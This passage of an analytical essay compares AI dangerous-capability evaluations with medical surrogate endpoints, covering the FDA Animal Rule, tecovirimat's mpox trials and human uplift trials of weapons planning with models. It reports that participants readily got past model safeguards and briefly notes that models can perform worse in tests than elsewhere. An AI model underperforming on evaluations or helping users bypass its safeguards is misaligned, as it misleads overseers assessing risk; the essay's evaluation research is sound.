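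The marker and the outcome may also share a cause. For example, patients who start with milder disease tend to do well on both. Newer AI models score higher on most tests, so across models, scores on a biology test will correlate with almost anything else that has grown since 2022, including the number of chatbot users.

Buyse and colleagues think the most important reason is that doctors act on the marker. A patient whose tumour has not disappeared may get stronger drugs after surgery, and those drugs can remove the difference in survival. AI developers deliberately do the same thing when they add extra safeguards in response to a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation. A very capable model could therefore contribute to less harm than a weaker one released without those safeguards.

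### Results from commercial AI products

The same statistics apply to ordinary AI products, whose outcomes can be observed. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from the streaming company Spotify, considers a company that wants to release a change because it improved a test score. The alternative is an A/B test, in which the company gives the change to randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest.

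Schultzberg proves that Prentice's condition and trial-level surrogacy are logically independent. For example, a series of product changes might each raise the test score by one or two points and affect users only through the score, as Prentice requires. For each change, a coin toss decides whether a higher score is good or bad for users, and the average effect on them is always exactly one point up or down. Prentice's condition then holds in every experiment, but the size of the score gain doesn't predict whether users benefited.

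Conversely, a test can predict average effects perfectly and still fail Prentice's condition. Suppose the average effect on the score equals the average effect on users in every experiment. If each user's own score is a noisy measurement, knowing which version the user had helps to predict how that user fared, even after accounting for the score, which violates the condition.

The company therefore has to learn the relationship from past changes for which it measured both effects. One past change is not enough, because the company can't tell from a single pair of numbers whether the relationship is stable or an accident. The past changes must also be of the same kind as the next one. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes in which the test predicts nothing, with an R² of zero in each, and shows that pooling them produces an R² of 0.81 only because one group has higher averages on both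 measures. Schultzberg regards comparisons across very different AI models as the extreme case of this mistake, which undermines the hope of making up for the rarity of catastrophes by pooling several generations of models.

Schultzberg applied the method to 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. The ratings were precise but predicted clicks poorly, with an R² of 0.02. Under the fitted rule, a headline could skip the A/B test only if its rating improved by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline still had to be tested. A measure more closely related to clicks than clarity might have predicted them better.

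Even a proxy that predicted the outcome in the past can stop doing so without anyone noticing. Once a company releases high-scoring changes without an A/B test, it stops collecting outcomes for those changes. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, the company aims for at most 10% of such releases to be useless or harmful. Partway through, large score gains stop predicting real gains, and the share rises to 31%. A monitor that watches the remaining A/B tests, which cover only changes with middling scores, detects the problem in 1.7% of runs. If the company runs A/B tests on a random 40% of the high-scoring changes, which Schultzberg calls audits, it detects the problem in 96% of runs.

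AI developers who release models on the strength of capability tests have no such audit for catastrophe.

### Two worlds with the same test results

To validate a capability test by regression, researchers would need data on many models, or many changes to models, showing the effect of each on both the test score and the rate of catastrophe. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so researchers have no outcome data and can't estimate the slope relating the two effects.

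Filling the outcome column with zeros does not help, because the fitted line would be flat whatever the scores were, implying that capability has no bearing on risk. A model that raised the annual chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in fifty would most probably still have a zero in that column.

Suppose a developer has released four models, one a year, and is about to release a fifth.

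| Model | Test score | Catastrophes that year | Annual risk in World A | Annual risk in World B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 4 | 80 | 0 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5 (planned) | 90 | not yet known | 0.1% | 20% |

In World A, would-be attackers fail because of problems that no model helps solve, such as quarrels within the group, so the risk does not change. In World B, they have been failing because they lack expertise, so the risk rises as models supply it.

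Researchers can see only the first three columns, which are the same in both worlds. Four years without a catastrophe hardly help them tell the worlds apart, because such a record has a probability of 99.6% in World A and 83% in World B. Someone who started with even odds would still give World B a 45% chance. Yet the fifth model is 200 times as dangerous in World B as in World A. Running the tests another ten thousand times would measure the scores more exactly but wouldn't show which world the researchers are in.

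Schultzberg proves a general version of this: a company's existing data are consistent with any failure rate from 0 to 100% among the changes it releases without an A/B test. Kaur similarly argues that if harmful answers come mostly from requests that users often make but testers almost never try, finding no harmful answers in red-teaming places no upper limit on harm in use. Drawing conclusions about unchecked cases from checked ones requires a further assumption.

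### Checking the path link by link

Worlds A and B do differ in something besides their risk. In World A, attackers with expert advice still fail, while in World B the advice was what they lacked. Someone who could study attackers, or people doing parts of a similar task, might tell the worlds apart before anybody died. The best reply to the problem of the empty column builds on this, and it has three premises:

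1. Someone who causes a catastrophe with a model's help has to pass through a known series of steps.
2. Researchers can measure how often each step leads to the next, because the early steps are safe enough or common enough to observe.
3. Multiplying those measurements gives the risk.

The first premise is reasonable for misuse. The model must have the relevant ability, and a person must be able to draw on it, be capable of the real task outside a study, attempt it, and succeed on a large scale. The premise fits loss of control less well, since that may involve no human attacker. The calculation also treats any path that researchers have not thought of as having zero risk.

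The second premise is true of some links and false of others.

| Link | What researchers can observe | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score to human performance | How well people do a task with and without the model, in a randomised trial | The relationship holds for later models and other tasks |
| Human performance to capability in the field | What real offenders achieve, mainly in cybercrime and fraud, where attacks are common | Volunteers on safe tasks resemble attackers on dangerous ones |
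| Capability to attempt | Attempts that a developer or the police detect | How many attempts go undetected, and how many capable people never try |
| Attempt to harm | The results of past attacks, most of them small and made without AI | Very large attacks succeed or fail for the same reasons as small ones |

The link from benchmark to human performance is the easiest to test, and in medicine it turned out to be weak. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a randomised trial in which people consulted language models about medical problems. The models alone identified the condition 95% of the time when given complete questions written by doctors. People using the models identified it 34% of the time, no better than people without them.

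Raman and colleagues then worked out where the 61 points went. Accuracy fell to 83% when patients wrote the questions, and to 64% when the questions came up over a conversation. They attribute the last 30 points to what people did with the answers. Researchers could find the earlier losses by reading conversations, but the last one showed up only because somebody had run a trial on people. (Researchers have also tested this link for biology, in a laboratory trial.)

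Benchmarks do not always exaggerate danger. Patients in a trial have little time and no training, whereas an attacker may be skilled and persistent. Models can also perform worse in tests than they do elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says researchers have observed this in experiments.

Multiplication, the third premise, is where most of the hidden assumptions come in. Let N be the number of people who would like to cause mass harm. Let C mean that one of them is capable of it with the model's help, A that the person makes an attempt during the year, and H that the attempt ends in catastrophe. Then

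expected catastrophes per year = N × P(C) × P(A | C) × P(H | C and A).

This is true by the definition of conditional probability, as long as researchers measure each factor among the people who passed the earlier steps. In practice, they would measure capability in volunteers, attempts among all of a model's users, and success in past attacks. Numerical risk models have to combine these figures as though they came from one population.

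The error can be large. Suppose separate studies find that 1% of ill-intentioned people are capable of an attack and 1% attempt one. If capability and attempts are unrelated, 1 in 10,000 of these people is both capable and trying, but if people try because they have become capable, the figure is 1 in 100. The studies would find the same two percentages in either case.

A treatment can improve a surrogate and still make the outcome worse, even when every link points in the expected direction and the surrogate is positively associated with the outcome. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) surveys work on this "surrogate paradox". Statisticians have found conditions that rule it out, but they have to check those conditions against data or assume them.

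The link-by-link argument is strongest when one factor is close to zero. A product of probabilities cannot exceed any one of them, so good evidence that almost nobody could carry out an attack with the model's help would put an upper limit on the risk, given a rough figure for N. Developers could make that case for weak models without knowing much about motives or how attacks unfold, but it becomes harder to make as models improve. Once it fails, the estimate depends on later links, such as how often a capable attempt kills thousands, which could vary even if everything up to the attempt were the same.

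### Surrogates, lesser harms and exposure

In medical terms, benchmarks and uplift trials are both surrogates. Nobody is hurt when a model answers a virology question or a volunteer completes a harmless laboratory task, so the results matter only for what they predict. An uplift trial is closer to the outcome because it includes people using the model.

A ransomware attack that closes a hospital for a day, or a poisoning that injures three people, is different because it is bad in itself. These lesser harms are like intermediate clinical endpoints. Weir and Taylor note that improving an intermediate endpoint can be worthwhile for patients even if they live no longer, and preventing small attacks is worthwhile even if we learn nothing from it about large ones. The comparison is imperfect because a patient whose disease progresses may later die of it, while most fraudsters and extortionists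 will not go on to attempt mass murder.

Counts of misuse attempts measure exposure, or how often people with bad intentions bring dangerous requests to a model. Exposure is essential for estimating total harm, but it doesn't show how much harm each request leads to, just as the number of people taking a drug doesn't show what the drug does to them. Test scores measure how often a model fails, but not how often it receives such requests in real use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. When they combined failure rates with estimates of how common the relevant requests are in real use, systems with similar scores differed about tenfold in implied risk.

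Lesser harms are also common enough to provide some of the missing outcome data. Researchers could compare many model releases, or many changes to safeguards, and check whether those that raised test scores also raised the rate of AI-assisted fraud or intrusion. Developers do not release models at random, so other changes over the same period would confound the comparison. Even a clear result would show only how much small harms change with test scores, and researchers would still have to argue that the same relationship holds for large harms.

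## Drugs approved when no human trial is possible

Medicine also has cases where the outcome can't be measured. Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it before vaccination led to its eradication, which the World Health Organization declared in 1980. Governments still want drugs against it in case someone releases virus from a hidden stock or rebuilds it in a laboratory. No company can show that such a drug saves patients, because nobody has smallpox and it would be unethical to infect volunteers. Drugs for anthrax and severe radiation sickness face much the same obstacle. Statisticians also can't validate a surrogate by comparing results across many trials, because there have been no trials.

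### The Animal Rule

The FDA created a separate route for these drugs in 2002. Under the Animal Rule, it can approve a drug on the strength of animal studies if researchers cannot ethically test its benefit in people and no accident or attack has given them a chance to study it in the field. FDA's *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002), which contains the rule and the agency's reasons for it, sets four conditions:

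- Scientists understand reasonably well how the disease or poison does its damage and how the drug prevents it.
- The drug works in more than one animal species expected to respond as humans would, or in one species that researchers have studied well enough to rely on alone.
- The animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people want, usually survival or the prevention of serious illness.
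- Data on how the drug behaves in animals and humans allow researchers to choose an effective human dose.

Requiring a known mechanism is unusual. A company with good human trials does not have to explain why its drug works. Doctors used quinine, and Edward Jenner vaccinated against smallpox, before scientists accepted that germs cause disease. One commenter asked the FDA to drop the requirement, but the agency kept it because an understood mechanism gives some assurance that a result in animals will apply to people.

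Another commenter argued that independent studies in a single species should be enough. The FDA replied that such studies make the animal finding more credible but don't show that it is relevant to humans. It pointed to "countless examples of treatments with favorable effects in animals" that had not worked in people.

The Animal Rule relaxes only the requirement for evidence of benefit. Companies still have to test safety in human volunteers, and they cannot use the rule if the drug can be approved another way. In 2000, for example, the FDA approved the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for people who had inhaled anthrax, partly because it reached concentrations in human blood that were associated with survival in animals. The agency counts this as approval based on a human surrogate, outside the Animal Rule.

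After approval, the company must also study the drug in patients if that ever becomes feasible and ethical. It must submit a plan for the study with its application, before any emergency. Once the study can go ahead, the FDA may withdraw the drug on the same grounds as under accelerated approval. The FDA's current *Animal Rule Summary* adds that patients should, if possible, be told before they take the drug that the evidence of benefit comes from animals alone.

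### How tecovirimat reached approval

Tecovirimat, sold as TPOXX, was the first drug the FDA approved for smallpox. SIGA Technologies developed it with US government money. Merchlinsky, Albright and colleagues, who worked at agencies that funded or tested the drug, recount its history in *The development and approval of tecoviromat (TPOXX®), the first antiviral against smallpox*.

Tecovirimat's mechanism is well understood. The drug blocks a protein that the virus uses to leave an infected cell and spread to others. It does not stop the virus from multiplying inside the cell, so the patient's immune system still has to clear the infection. In mice with weakened immune systems, the disease returned when treatment stopped.

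Finding a suitable animal was harder. Smallpox naturally infects only humans. When researchers gave the virus to monkeys, many survived, and doses high enough to kill all of them caused a disease resembling the rare forms of smallpox rather than the typical one. In 2011 a panel of FDA advisers agreed that companies could use related viruses in animals susceptible to them, and recommended several such models. SIGA used monkeys infected with monkeypox virus and rabbits infected with rabbitpox virus.

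The monkeys developed a rash about four days after infection, and untreated monkeys were usually near death by about day ten. In the rabbit studies, treatment or placebo also began on day four. Every rabbit on placebo became so ill that researchers had to put it down, while nearly every treated rabbit survived at each of the four doses tested.

The FDA based the human dose on the monkeys, because they needed more of the drug in their blood than the rabbits did. It also aimed for the level that reduced illness in monkeys as much as possible, which was higher than the level needed to improve survival. SIGA then ran a safety trial in 449 healthy volunteers, 359 of whom took tecovirimat. Even at its lowest point between doses, the drug's concentration in their blood was four to eight times that in the monkeys.

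An FDA advisory committee voted unanimously for tecovirimat in May 2018, and the agency approved it that July. By then SIGA had delivered two million courses to the national emergency stockpile. The label, reproduced in CenterWatch's *Tpoxx tecovirimat*, warns that survival rates in the animal studies "may not be predictive of survival rates in clinical practice".

The FDA has also specified the study it would want if smallpox came back. *NDA Approval*, its 2022 letter licensing intravenous tecovirimat, calls for a comparison of tecovirimat, a second drug called brincidofovir, and the two together. The letter doesn't mention a placebo group, which would be hard to defend in an epidemic of such a deadly disease. But the FDA also approved brincidofovir under the Animal Rule (Oakes 2021, *Smallpox antiviral approved under FDA's Animal Rule*), so if all three groups fared equally well, doctors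 might not know whether both drugs had worked or neither had.

### The mpox trials

Researchers got a chance to test tecovirimat in people with mpox, the disease caused by monkeypox virus. The European Union had licensed the drug for both smallpox and mpox in January 2022, months before mpox spread around the world. The animal evidence was in one way more direct for mpox than for smallpox, because the monkeys had been infected with monkeypox virus itself.

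The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (26 March 2026) covers four randomised, placebo-controlled trials that have results. One of them, PALM007, took place in two hospitals in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where clade I, the more dangerous type of the virus, is common. Half the patients were 11 or younger, and 65% had more than 100 skin lesions. The other three enrolled mostly men with clade II, the type behind the 2022 outbreak.

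| Trial | Patients randomised | Median days ill before treatment | Healing, tecovirimat against placebo | Ratio of healing rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALM007 | 597 | 6 | Median 7 against 8 days | 1.13 (0.97 to 1.31) |
| STOMP | 413 | 8 | 83% against 84% healed by day 29 | 0.98 (0.74 to 1.31) |
| UNITY | 480 | 9 | Median 17.5 against 17.6 days | 1.02 (0.92 to 1.12) |
| PLATINUM-UK | 35 | 7 | Median 6 against 6 days | 0.93 (0.42 to 2.02) |

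A ratio of 1 means patients healed equally fast with and without the drug. UNITY's times are longer because its investigators waited for new skin to cover every lesion, whereas the others counted a skin lesion as resolved once it had scabbed over. The EMA had only summary results for UNITY.

None of the trials showed a significant benefit. PALM007's results do not rule out healing up to about 30% faster with the drug, but UNITY's make more than a small difference unlikely. The investigators stopped STOMP early because an interim analysis indicated that continuing would be futile. In that trial, tecovirimat also relieved pain no better than placebo, according to *Tecovirimat Is Safe but Ineffective as Treatment for Clade II Mpox* (2025) from NIAID, the US institute that funded the trial. A few hints did favour the drug. In UNITY, for example, 4.5% of patients on tecovirimat developed new complications,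 compared with 8.1% on placebo.

Meanwhile, doctors had prescribed tecovirimat to about 7,100 Americans with mpox through a special access programme. More than 76% recovered without lasting effects, but the programme had no comparison group, and the EMA gave its results little weight. The PALM007 trial had fewer than a tenth as many patients but was far more informative because half of them took a placebo.

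### Treatment that may have come too late

SIGA argues that the trials tested the drug too late in the illness. Tecovirimat stops the virus from spreading through the body, and in mpox much of that spread is probably over by the time lesions appear. Patients generally needed a visible lesion to join a trial, and by then they had typically been ill for six to nine days.

The monkey data support this. In one of the original studies, monkeys treated from day four or five had far fewer lesions than untreated monkeys, while those treated from day six had about as many as the untreated ones. SIGA has since begun another study with clade II virus, in which the disease is milder and rarely kills the animals. Interim results show the largest benefit when treatment began two days after infection, before any lesions appeared, and a smaller benefit when it began on day five. Treatment from day nine or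 13 made no difference.

Some of the PALM007 results also suggest that the drug works better when given early. The ratio of healing rates was 1.30 among patients treated within four days of first symptoms, 1.12 at five to seven days, and 1.03 after that. But the interval for the earliest group runs from 0.97 to 1.73, and SIGA chose several of its supporting analyses after seeing the data. In STOMP, a quarter of the patients began treatment within five days, and their results slightly favoured placebo. Patients also had to remember when they fell ill, and the trials did not define which symptom counted as the first.

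The EMA's outside experts doubted that the monkey studies could show when to treat people. Researchers injected the virus into the monkeys' blood and counted days from that moment, whereas doctors rarely know when a patient caught mpox. In people, the virus also multiplies mainly in the mucous membranes, at least in clade II. The agency considered SIGA's explanation plausible but found no convincing evidence that earlier treatment works.

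### Opposite conclusions for mpox and smallpox

The EMA's medicines committee concluded that the benefits of tecovirimat no longer outweighed its risks in mpox and recommended removing mpox from the licence. It concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks in smallpox. SIGA must continue to report new evidence every year and run a controlled trial if smallpox breaks out.

The committee gave several reasons for treating smallpox and mpox differently. The diseases follow different courses, so the mpox results are not "of direct relevance" to smallpox. The original monkey studies used a lethal infection meant to resemble human smallpox, and most mpox patients are much less ill. In a smallpox emergency, doctors would also be looking for cases and could treat people sooner. Smallpox patients would have few other treatments, and no trial is currently possible.

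These are good reasons for keeping a reasonably safe drug available, but they don't make the mpox trials irrelevant. Expecting tecovirimat to work against smallpox means assuming that its effect carries over from monkeys to people and from monkeypox virus to smallpox virus. The trials tested the first assumption while keeping the virus the same, and the expected benefit did not appear. That should lower confidence in the smallpox claim at least a little, unless late treatment fully explains the result.

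The mpox trials also mostly measured how long skin took to heal, whereas SIGA's main animal studies counted survivors. The drug may not affect healing and survival in the same way. *Effects of treatment delay on efficacy of tecovirimat* (2018) reports that treatment begun as late as day eight improved survival in monkeys with a lethal infection, but only treatment begun before day five protected them from illness. A drug given late might therefore save some smallpox patients without visibly speeding their recovery. The EMA found no significant difference in deaths in the mpox trials, but trials of a few hundred patients could miss a difference if deaths were uncommon.

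Tecovirimat's efficacy against smallpox therefore remains unknown. The animal results did not predict how the drug performed against the closest human disease available for testing, though the test conditions may have made it look less effective than it is.

### What an AI version of the rule would need

AI developers could not simply copy the Animal Rule, because it assumes that researchers can establish a drug's safety in people. Stockpiling tecovirimat for smallpox is fairly low-risk because, if the drug doesn't work, governments will have wasted money and patients will have had false hope. But nobody can confirm that an AI model is safe, and a mistake could contribute to the catastrophe. A regulator would therefore have reason to demand stronger evidence than the FDA does under this rule.

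Animal studies also have a hard endpoint. Untreated monkeys and rabbits died or nearly died, so researchers could see whether the drug kept animals alive. AI developers have no equivalent for most catastrophes, although they can observe whether a model breaks into a simulated network.

Requiring a mechanism would still be useful. A developer would have to explain what currently keeps would-be attackers from succeeding and how the model changes that, since Worlds A and B differed on this point. Tecovirimat shows how detailed the explanation may have to be. Scientists knew which protein the drug blocked, but not whether blocking it would still help a patient who had been ill for a week. Similarly, a model's advice might help an attacker a great deal in choosing a plan but very little once the attacker is stuck on practical work, or the reverse.

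Developers would also need several kinds of test with different weaknesses. SIGA's monkey and rabbit studies agreed with each other, but both started treatment a set number of days after a known infection, which doctors can rarely do. AI tests may also share a flaw. If every study uses volunteers who have only a few hours, their agreement is weak evidence about what an attacker could do with a year. When tests disagree, developers could follow the FDA's approach to choosing the dose and rely on the least favourable result, which for an AI model would come from the test in which it gave the most dangerous help.

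The duty to test would be the easiest part to adopt. Before releasing a model, a developer could state which real events would provide evidence about the model's risk, what records it would keep for investigators, and which findings would lead it to withdraw the model or strengthen its safeguards. The European licence for tecovirimat included a modest version of this in the form of an annual review of new evidence. The third review led to the reassessment that ended in the mpox recommendation.

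Planning trials before an outbreak matters because the opportunity to run them may not last. The PLATINUM-UK mpox trial had a target of 500 patients but closed after recruiting 35. The EMA's experts would like a trial of early treatment, but they do not think one is currently feasible because mpox cases have fallen so much.

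## Uplift trials that score written plans and test answers

An uplift trial compares people who use a model with people who do the same task without it, to measure how much the model helps. In the trials described here, the outcome is a score on a test or an expert's mark for a written plan of attack. Nobody carries out the plan, so a developer can run the trial before releasing the model.

### How researchers set up a trial

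Researchers usually recruit beginners, because the main fear is that a model will supply expertise an attacker lacks. Some trials use people with doctorates. Researchers assign participants to the two groups, ideally at random. Participants given the model often use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, so the trial measures what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards.

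The control group can normally use the internet but not AI, a rule that is hard to enforce now that search engines put AI answers above their results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) had its control group switch to a Google view without those answers and tracked all use of the models on its own platform, but could not rule out that somebody used a chatbot elsewhere. Such cheating would make the two groups more alike, so the trial would understate the uplift.

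A developer can also compare its new model with an older one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a small trial that compares Beam, the company's new model, with one already released. Anyone can download Beam, so it makes sense to test what it adds to the models attackers can already get. But if each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 3 percentage points over the last, every release may look harmless even though five releases raise it by 15 points. Only a comparison with people who have no AI would measure the total increase.

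Researchers mark test answers against a key. Experts score written plans using a guide, without being told which plans had a model's help. This blinding only partly works, because a model's help can show in the writing. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, answers from people with models were about 38 words longer on average and more often contained step-by-step lists. An expert might guess that a model helped with such a plan, or overrate the plan because it is well written. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists "superficial fluency or verbosity" among the ways AI can raise a score without improving the ability researchers want to measure.

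Researchers should also decide beforehand how large an effect would count as dangerous. Otherwise a developer eager to release its model can look at the result and set the threshold slightly above it.

### The same ratio, different risks

Suppose people succeed at a task with probability p₀ without the model and p₁ with it. The ratio p₁/p₀ is how many times as likely success becomes with the model, and the difference p₁ − p₀ is the expected number of extra successes per attempt.

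| Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 4 | 0.3 points | 3 |
| 1% | 4% | 4 | 3 points | 30 |
| 20% | 80% | 4 | 60 points | 600 |

A developer could truthfully report a fourfold uplift in all three cases.

Some studies report an odds ratio instead. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and an 80% chance has odds of 4. Going from 50% to 80% gives an odds ratio of 4, though success has become only 1.6 times as likely. Zhang and colleagues' main result, that beginners with models were "4.16× more accurate" than the control group (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose by some 12 points, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high.

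Scores on a plan are further removed from risk, because someone who gets half the steps right does not necessarily have a 50% chance of success. If an attack has ten necessary steps, and a person's score is the chance of getting each one right independently of the others, the chance of getting through all ten is the score raised to the tenth power.

| Score without the model | Score with it | Ratio of scores | Chance of success without | Chance of success with |
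|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 2.0 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 45% | 90% | 2.0 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3 |
| 80% | 90% | 1.1 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 3 |

A modest rise in a high score increases an attacker's chance of success much more than doubling a low score, which still leaves the attacker almost certain to fail. Real attackers can notice a mistake and try again, which would make the chance of success rise less steeply with the score. Even so, a ratio of scores is hard to interpret unless researchers also report the scores themselves.

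### The first trials and a larger test of beginners

RAND, a US research institute, and OpenAI published the first well-known trials in 2024. RAND had 15 small teams plan a biological attack, randomly assigning each to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023 and refused some of the teams' requests.

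OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant. These results were reassuring about the models of the time, but the trials were too small to exclude a moderate effect.

Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, gave beginners much stronger models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models could consult several of them, and did better than those without on seven of the eight sets.

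| Task | Internet only | With models | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A biology programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| A long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

The long design problem was the exception. Everyone received the published paper that documented the method, so a model had less to add. The uplift a trial finds depends heavily on what the control group already has.

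The study covered many questions but involved few people. Ten participants without a scientific background did all the question sets over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47 with technical backgrounds did the programming and design tasks, usually one each. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than the people using models. On one set of biology questions, a model alone scored 60.5%, while beginners using models scored 42.2%. People could therefore improve by learning to use the existing models better, without any new release. The models had their normal safeguards, but 89.6% of the participants who used them gave no sign of trouble getting past those safeguards.

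### Anthropic's trials

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, listed a trial only for Anthropic. The company had tested Claude Opus 4 by asking people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people worked for up to two days with either basic internet resources or Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed guide covering the key steps.

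The trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. In the *System card* (2025), the report published with the model, Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out a level of help that called for them. Anthropic later described the decision as a precaution. It could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would meaningfully help people with a basic scientific education, but it had not shown that the model would enable an attack.

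For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic set a harder task, in which biologists with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol in virology. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with the internet alone. Anthropic ran a similar trial for Opus 4.6, and another for Claude Mythos Preview, described in its *System Card* (2026) of 7 April. *Section 2*, a published summary of that card's risk evaluations, lists the average number of critical failures, or serious mistakes, in the protocols:

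| Model used | Average critical failures |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |

Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate exercise on catastrophic scenarios, experts judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

People made more serious mistakes with Opus 4.6 than with the earlier Opus 4.5. Either Opus 4.6 was worse at this task or the trials were too small to rank the models reliably. People using Mythos Preview scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for a control group with only the internet, a ratio of about 1.7. That ratio is lower than the one for Opus 4.5, although people made fewer serious mistakes with Mythos Preview. With the control group at 0.37, even a perfect score would give a ratio of only 2.7, so no model could reach a danger threshold set at three times the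 control score.

Anthropic relies less on control groups in its more recent cards. It now uses a lower threshold, CB-1, for significant help to people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one, CB-2, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that experts developed scenarios with the model and then rated how much it had helped, from 0 (no more than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Anthropic also says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

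In another exercise for Mythos 5.1, five biologists and a group of experts in using language models worked together to write plans for protecting crops from an imaginary engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell plans by plant-disease specialists from plans by other biologists. Seven of the nine participants thought they could not have done the task without the model.

The newest results, for Claude Mythos 5.2, follow the same pattern. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, believed that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed.

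These estimates are useful, but they replace the control group's performance with a guess. A participant who has spent 16 hours working with a model cannot directly know how the same 16 hours would have gone without it.

### Amazon's trial across four types of weapon

The largest of these trials did use control groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights that tested whether an unreleased model helped people plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. More than 2,000 people registered, and 527 took part. Participants had limited training in the relevant science, typically at least one college course but no completed degree. Each received a fictional attacker's life story, a target and a budget, then wrote a plan either for an attack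 meant to cause at least 100 casualties or for smuggling nuclear material.

The study tests writing a plan separately from improving one. For each weapon type, one group wrote plans with the model and another wrote them using only a search engine. A third group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security scored every plan blind, and more experts joined when the scores were far apart.

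Gupta and colleagues set their threshold in advance. A measure counted towards "material uplift" only if the improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level, after correcting for multiple comparisons, and was at least 10% of the measure's range. It also had to meet both conditions for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met the standard.

| Type of attack | Material uplift | Share rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
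|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 21% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | Not assessed |

The right-hand columns contain average expert estimates for plans written or revised with the model, from whichever panel gave the lower figure. For chemical attacks, the model's instruction was often as good as an expert's, but plans made with its help were not materially better than those people wrote with a search engine. Red-teaming without a control group would have made the model look about equally alarming for chemical and radiological attacks.

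For at least one weapon type, the model had significant effects on both new and revised plans, but in opposite directions, so a trial that tested only one kind of plan could have misled its readers. However, nobody spent a second day revising without the model, so the extra day could explain part of any improvement in the revised plans.

The 10% rule also considers only the absolute increase and ignores the ratio. If a model raised the chance that an attempted mass-casualty attack succeeds from 1% to 9%, the 8-point increase would be too small to count as material. Yet if ten people tried each year, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from one per decade to nine. A rule suited to scores on an 11-point scale can be far too lenient for the probability of a catastrophe.

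In response to the radiological result, Amazon trained the model on examples of the problem and updated the filter that screens its conversations. When Amazon repeated the trial, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### An expert's opinion of a document

A plan-writing trial uses a written plan as a surrogate for doing the work, and someone's opinion of that plan as a surrogate for whether it would succeed. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their experts' estimates are therefore projections.

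Experts can disagree widely. Of the three chemists who assessed Mythos 5.1, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a score of 0. Averaging the ratings would hide the disagreement without showing who was right. More experts would make the average steadier, but they might all share a mistaken idea of which steps are hard.

Experts in most fields learn from seeing their predictions fail, as a doctor does after misjudging a patient's chances. No grader has watched hundreds of these plans succeed or fail, so we don't know how an expert's "11%" relates to how often such plans would work. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by comparing the estimates with how often known historical plots led to an attack, but past plotters and their plans may have little in common with volunteers following a script.

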